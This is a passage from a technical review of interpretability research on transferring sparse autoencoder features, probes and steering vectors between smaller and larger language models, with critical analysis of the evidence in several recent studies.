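The moved autoencoder is a good starting point for further training. On Pythia 160M, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation for the stitch. Its feature directions also turned less during training than randomly initialised ones, which Chen and colleagues take to suggest that the stitch places features near their final positions.

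The small turns may have another cause. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If many different feature lists describe the same states about equally well, training may settle on one close to its starting point. The saved computation is real either way, but the small turns are weak evidence that the large model uses the small model's features.

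### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues score each feature by how similarly it behaves before and after the move. For feature i at token t, they compute an attribution:

attribution = f_i(x_t) × v_i[next token]

The vector v_i holds the feature's logit weights, obtained by multiplying its writing direction by the unembedding. They show how much the feature would raise each token's score if its output went straight to the end of the model. If a feature fires with strength 5 on "New" and its weight for "York" is 0.4, its attribution there is 5 × 0.4 = 2. The attribution correlation is the Pearson correlation, over many tokens, between the feature's attribution in the small model and the moved feature's attribution in the large model. The logit weights leave out the effects of every block above the cut, so attribution is only a rough guide to a feature's effect on predictions.

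Most features score much higher than with a random stitch, but some don't transfer and a few seem to change sign. To find out which kinds transfer well, Chen and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its grammar, punctuation and function words but replacing the content words. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a feature as structural if it fired somewhere in the original and all five rewrites, and as semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and one for food would be semantic.

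In GPT-2, structural features transfer consistently well. Semantic features are split, with many transferring among the best and many among the worst. Pythia and Gemma show a similar pattern.

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while their structural features stay much the same. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that structural features fire more often, so their directions have more variance and training on squared error favours them.

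This could happen even between models of the same width. Every model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions, and two models may combine different ones. Suppose one feature fires on 10% of tokens and another on 0.1%, never together and always with strength 1. The small model writes both to a single coordinate s, and the large model writes them to separate coordinates. The best linear up map then writes 0.99s to the frequent feature's coordinate and 0.01s to the rare one's, even when the rare feature fires.

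The rewriting test itself also favours frequent features. If a feature fires at random on 10% of tokens, it has an 88% chance of firing somewhere in a 20-token sentence and a 46% chance of doing so in all six versions. For a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, the chance of firing in all six is about 1 in 27,000. A frequent feature can therefore pass as structural without having anything to do with structure. (Mistakes run the other way too. One Pythia feature fires on words ending in "-bility", which is a matter of word form, and the test labels it semantic.)

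Comparing structural and semantic features that fire equally often would separate the two explanations. If the gap disappeared, frequency would be enough to explain it. Frequency seems the stronger explanation for now, because this experiment follows only features from the small model's autoencoder. It can show that one of those features fails to cross, but a claim about the large model's extra dimensions needs a list of features that only the large model has.

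### Features found only in the larger model

No published study appears to list which features cross in each direction between a small and a large model of the same family. The most suitable tool is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models with a shared set of features. A feature used to reconstruct only one model's activations is specific to that model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the set for each model, but it compares models with different architectures, not different sizes.

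*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison by size. It paired the autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B by how strongly their activations correlate. The paired features were most similar in the middle of the models, with an SVCCA score of 0.73 between layer 14 of the 2B and layer 19 of the 9B. Early layers scored about 0.35, and random pairings mostly scored below 0.02. The Gemma stitches cut the models later, at layers 20 and 33, where the features may match less well, but the evidence is mixed because raw activation correlations were also high in some late layers. The method also gives every feature in the smaller list a partner, however poor the match, so it can't show which features have no counterpart.

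Other evidence is indirect. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trains autoencoders on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and concludes that larger models contain more separable factors. But its autoencoders let more features fire per token in wider models, which could account for part of the increase. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) finds that features devoted to a single token make up 0.47% of the autoencoder's features for Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% for the 9B. This could mean that the larger model uses less of its capacity for individual words, but the share also depends on the size of the autoencoder, and the comparison covers only two models.

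*BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text on which one model outperforms another, compared 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama and OLMo. The larger models did better on dialect, non-standard spellings and bibliography formatting. The larger OLMo, for example, did better on double commas in church registries. Many of these patterns are structural, so a larger model's advantage isn't limited to more specific meanings. The 7B Llama, however, did better than the 13B on runs of tabs in stories. These results measure differences in prediction and don't show how the models' internal states differ.

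Any future list of features that appear only in the larger model would need a control for the seed effect that Paulo and Belrose found, because two autoencoders trained on the same 9B model with different random seeds would also disagree about many features. The number of features missing from the 2B model is informative only if it is well above the number on which those two autoencoders disagree.

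### Entropy and attention features

Chen and colleagues checked whether three features with an identifiable function in GPT-2 small keep that function when moved to GPT-2 medium.

Two of the features are entropy features, which affect how confident a prediction is. They write large vectors in directions that the unembedding barely reads, defined here as those with the smallest 2% of its singular values. Such a vector favours no particular token, but the model rescales the whole state before the unembedding, so the vector shrinks everything else and flattens the prediction. After the move to GPT-2 medium, both features still write large vectors, mainly in directions that its unembedding barely reads.

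The third is an attention deactivation feature. An attention head often attends to the first token of the text when it has nothing relevant to copy, which in effect switches it off. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that pushes a later head towards this state. When they removed the feature's contribution to the head's input, the head attended less to the first token. In GPT-2 medium, the moved feature had the same effect on one head but the opposite effect on another, and Chen and colleagues don't know why.

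This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only three features in one pair of models, all moved from the smaller model to the larger. GPT-2 medium has 224 attention heads above the cut, so finding one that responds as expected is weaker evidence than predicting the head in advance would be. The deactivation feature also changed in one respect, as its component in the directions that the unembedding barely reads rose from 0.27 to 0.77.

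### Probes and steering vectors use different maps

A probe gives a state a score, x·w, where w is the probe's direction. To use a small model's probe on a large model's state, replace x with down(y):

(y P↓ + b↓)·w = y·(P↓ w) + constant

The probe's direction in the large model is therefore P↓w, whereas a steering vector v becomes vP↑. The two rules give the same result if the maps only rotate, but not if they stretch. For example, if the large model represents a feature on a scale ten times as large, a steering vector of size 1 in the small model becomes one of size 10 in the large model, while a probe weight of 1 becomes 0.1.

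Moving a probe from the smaller model to the larger one therefore tests the down map, while moving a steering vector in the same direction tests the up map. Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia 70M to 160M on eight yes-or-no classification tasks. Some probes read 1 to 50 autoencoder features, and others read the whole state. Averaged over the tasks, whole-state probes trained on the 70M model and applied to the 160M model's down-mapped states were about as accurate as probes trained on the 160M model.

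The feature-based probes also did better than random features on most tasks, but they failed on code and on identifying languages. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features fixed both, so the down map must have kept the information, but with scales or offsets that differed from those the original probe was trained on. GPT-2 gave similar results. Code and foreign-language text are rare in OpenWebText, which may explain why the scales were off.

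Probes may be easier to move between models than steering vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) moved both between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using the appropriate rule for each, and tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, for a total of twelve cases. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes, and the moved steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of its own steering vectors. The steering vector kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. The models' own probes were nearly perfect, which makes losses look small on this scale. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79% and still did better than the steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases.

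These models are similar in size, so the result is not evidence about the effect of model size. But it suggests that comparing a probe with a steering vector, both moved from a small model to a large one, mixes the effect of the map's direction with the effect of the type of tool.

Sadeghi and Becker also found that the best probe direction and the best steering direction differ within a single model. Let Δμ be the difference between the average states with and without the concept, and let Σ_W be the covariance of the states within each group. The best probe direction is close to Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, which gives less weight to directions where the states vary a lot for other reasons. The best steering direction is closer to Δμ. When both were scaled to disturb unrelated text equally, the best probe direction for truthfulness changed the models' answers 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. Moving a probe from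 one model to another and steering with it would therefore lose some of the effect, even if the map between the models were perfect.

Sudakov and colleagues tested probes that detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions. Their MATCHA maps gave an AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.693 when they fed the shallower model's state to the deeper model's probe, and 0.658 in the other direction. The simpler Command-V maps gave 0.601 and 0.605, respectively. The deeper models' probes may just be better, so the difference can't be attributed to the maps without each probe's score on its own model.

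### Steering Gemma into other languages

The most detailed comparison of small-to-large and large-to-small stitching is an experiment in making Gemma 2 answer English prompts in another language. For each language, Chen and colleagues averaged the states on text from European Parliament proceedings, subtracted the average on English text, and scaled the difference to a vector of length 1. During generation, they set each state's component along this vector to its average value on text in the chosen language. When they moved a vector to another model, they recalculated that average there, so the experiment tests the vector's direction, not its strength.

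The table gives the share of 163 replies that were in the chosen language, for nine of the 20 languages and for the average across all 20. "Own" means a vector built on the model being steered.

| Language | 2B, own | 2B, vector from 9B (down) | 9B, own | 9B, vector from 2B (up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Swedish | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
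| Danish | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Greek | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Czech | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| French | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Portuguese | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Hungarian | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average of 20 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The German and Spanish vectors work in both directions. The Greek vector works about half the time when mapped down and almost never when mapped up. The down-mapped vector does better for 15 of the 20 languages, the up-mapped vector does better only for German, and the other four are tied. Greek accounts for a third of the total difference.

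Chen and colleagues found that vectors for languages more common in OpenWebText transfer better, which fits the frequency explanation for semantic features. Both Gemma models have a strong Greek direction, so a feature can fail to cross even when both models have it. But frequency doesn't explain why Greek crosses only one way, because both maps were trained on the same text.

The 9B model's own vectors are weak for several languages. Its French vector produces French in 9% of replies, while the one borrowed from the 2B model does so in 69%, so the 9B model can be steered into French. The ten weakest languages are Finnish, French, Hungarian, Italian, Lithuanian, Latvian, Dutch, Polish, Portuguese and Romanian. They occupy consecutive rows in a table sorted by language code, from "fi" to "ro". A real weakness in the model is unlikely to follow alphabetical order, so a fault in that part of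 the experiment seems more likely.

Averaged over all 20 languages, moved vectors achieve 54% of the receiving model's own result going down and 71% going up, but the upward figure is high only because the 9B model's own results are so low. For the six languages where the 9B model's own vector works in at least half of replies (Czech, Danish, German, Greek, Spanish and Swedish), the figures are 69% going down and 45% going up. The plot by Chen and colleagues caps each language's ratio at 1, so French counts as a perfect upward transfer.

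Steering towards formatting instructions also worked worse from small models to large ones than the reverse, though unfamiliar template tokens may have interfered. Instructions about letter case transferred best from large to small.

### Steering vectors that work in larger models

Other studies have had more success moving vectors from small models to large ones. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* moved vectors from Gemma 2 2B to 9B for multiple-choice tasks, using maps trained on ten million tokens. The score was how much the model preferred one answer over the other. Across questions, the moved vectors and the 9B model's own vectors gave highly correlated scores, with small differences. The small differences are more informative than the correlation, because the model strongly prefers one answer on some questions even without steering, and that alone makes the two sets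 of scores correlate. Moved directions for dogs, capital letters and French also had the intended effect in the 9B model.

The same paper argues that the two models' autoencoder features are linearly related, because a regression predicts the 2B model's feature directions from the 9B model's with an error of about 114. This evidence doesn't hold up, because unrelated features would give about the same error. If each of the 16,384 feature directions has length 1, as is usual, the matrix they form has a norm of 128. A regression with 3,584 predictors and 16,384 unrelated rows would explain 22% of the squared norm by chance and leave an error of about 113. The two autoencoders were trained separately, so there is no reason for feature 500 in one to correspond to feature 500 in the other.

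Vitenko provides the largest upward test. The steering direction is the average change in state across 35 points where Qwen3 1.7B was about to doubt its work in a single maths solution. At each point, a separate network described the state in words, Vitenko edited the description so that the solution would continue without a check, and another network turned the edited text back into a state. Adding the direction at paragraph breaks makes the model check itself less and reason more briefly.

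| Model steered | Vitenko's 1.7B direction | Difference of means, built on the steered model | Difference of means, moved from the 1.7B | Random direction, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 31.9% | 26.7% | 22.0% | −6.6% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 30.2% | 25.9% | 30.6%* | −7.2% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 35.1% | not run | not run | −3.5%* |

The figures are the share of tokens saved on 400 maths questions, except those marked *, which come from a different set of development questions. Negative figures mean longer answers. On the 1.7B model itself, the direction saved 30.2% of tokens. Accuracy fell by less than one point in the larger models.

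The moved direction did better than the larger models' own difference-of-means directions, but it was built by a different method. When both directions are differences of means, the one moved from the 1.7B model to the 8B model keeps 82% of the saving from the 8B model's own direction (22.0 against 26.7). Vitenko also tuned the strength for each model, choosing the allowed setting whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's, so the similar savings across sizes are partly a result of the tuning. On hard competition problems, steering lowered the larger models' accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

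*The Master Key Hypothesis* (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an asymmetry in the opposite direction from the language results. It transferred vectors built from the difference between a model's states before and after post-training, and transfer to a larger model usually gave bigger relative improvements than transfer to a smaller one. A vector from Qwen3 4B raised the 14B base model's score on a maths benchmark from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. The paper concludes that steering amplifies abilities the receiving model gained in pretraining. If so, a bigger gain in a larger model may reflect how much that model can already do, and it doesn't measure the accuracy of the small-to-large map. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) also found that vectors from smaller models can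 control larger ones.

### Why a direction can cross when a whole state can't

An up-stitch replaces every state in the large model at the cut, so the upper blocks lose whatever the map fails to predict. Mapping the 8B model's states into the 1.7B model's space and back with Vitenko's maps preserves only 58% of their variance. Steering adds one vector to the large model's own states, so the upper blocks still receive all of the lower layers' results.

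A steering vector built as a difference of means also averages away much of the map's error. Let Δx and Δy be the differences between the average states on two groups of texts, such as Greek and English, in the small and large models. Let e = y − up(x) be the map's error on each token. The up map is affine, so

Δx P↑ = Δy − Δe

where Δe is the difference between the average errors in the two groups. An error that is equally common in both groups cancels, and so does the bias vector. The map can be wrong about most of a state, and the vector will still cross if those mistakes have nothing to do with the concept.

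The remaining error may also do little harm. Suppose the moved direction u′ is at an angle θ to the large model's direction u, so that u′ = cos θ · u + sin θ · n, where n is perpendicular to u. If cos θ is 0.6, steering 1.67 times as hard gives the full push along u, plus an unwanted push of 1.33 along n. A push in an arbitrary direction often has little effect on the answers. In Vitenko's tests on the 1.7B model, random vectors as large as the state changed accuracy by less than half a point, although they usually made the answers longer.

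The formula also implies that a direction should fail to cross when the map makes systematic errors on the relevant text. If the up map does this on Greek, Δe is large and the moved vector points the wrong way. Checking this needs no further training, because Chen and colleagues' experiment produced each model's own vector for every language. If the moved Greek vector were close to the receiving model's own vector going down but not going up, the up map would be the cause. If it were equally close in both directions, the difference would have to come from how the two models respond to steering.
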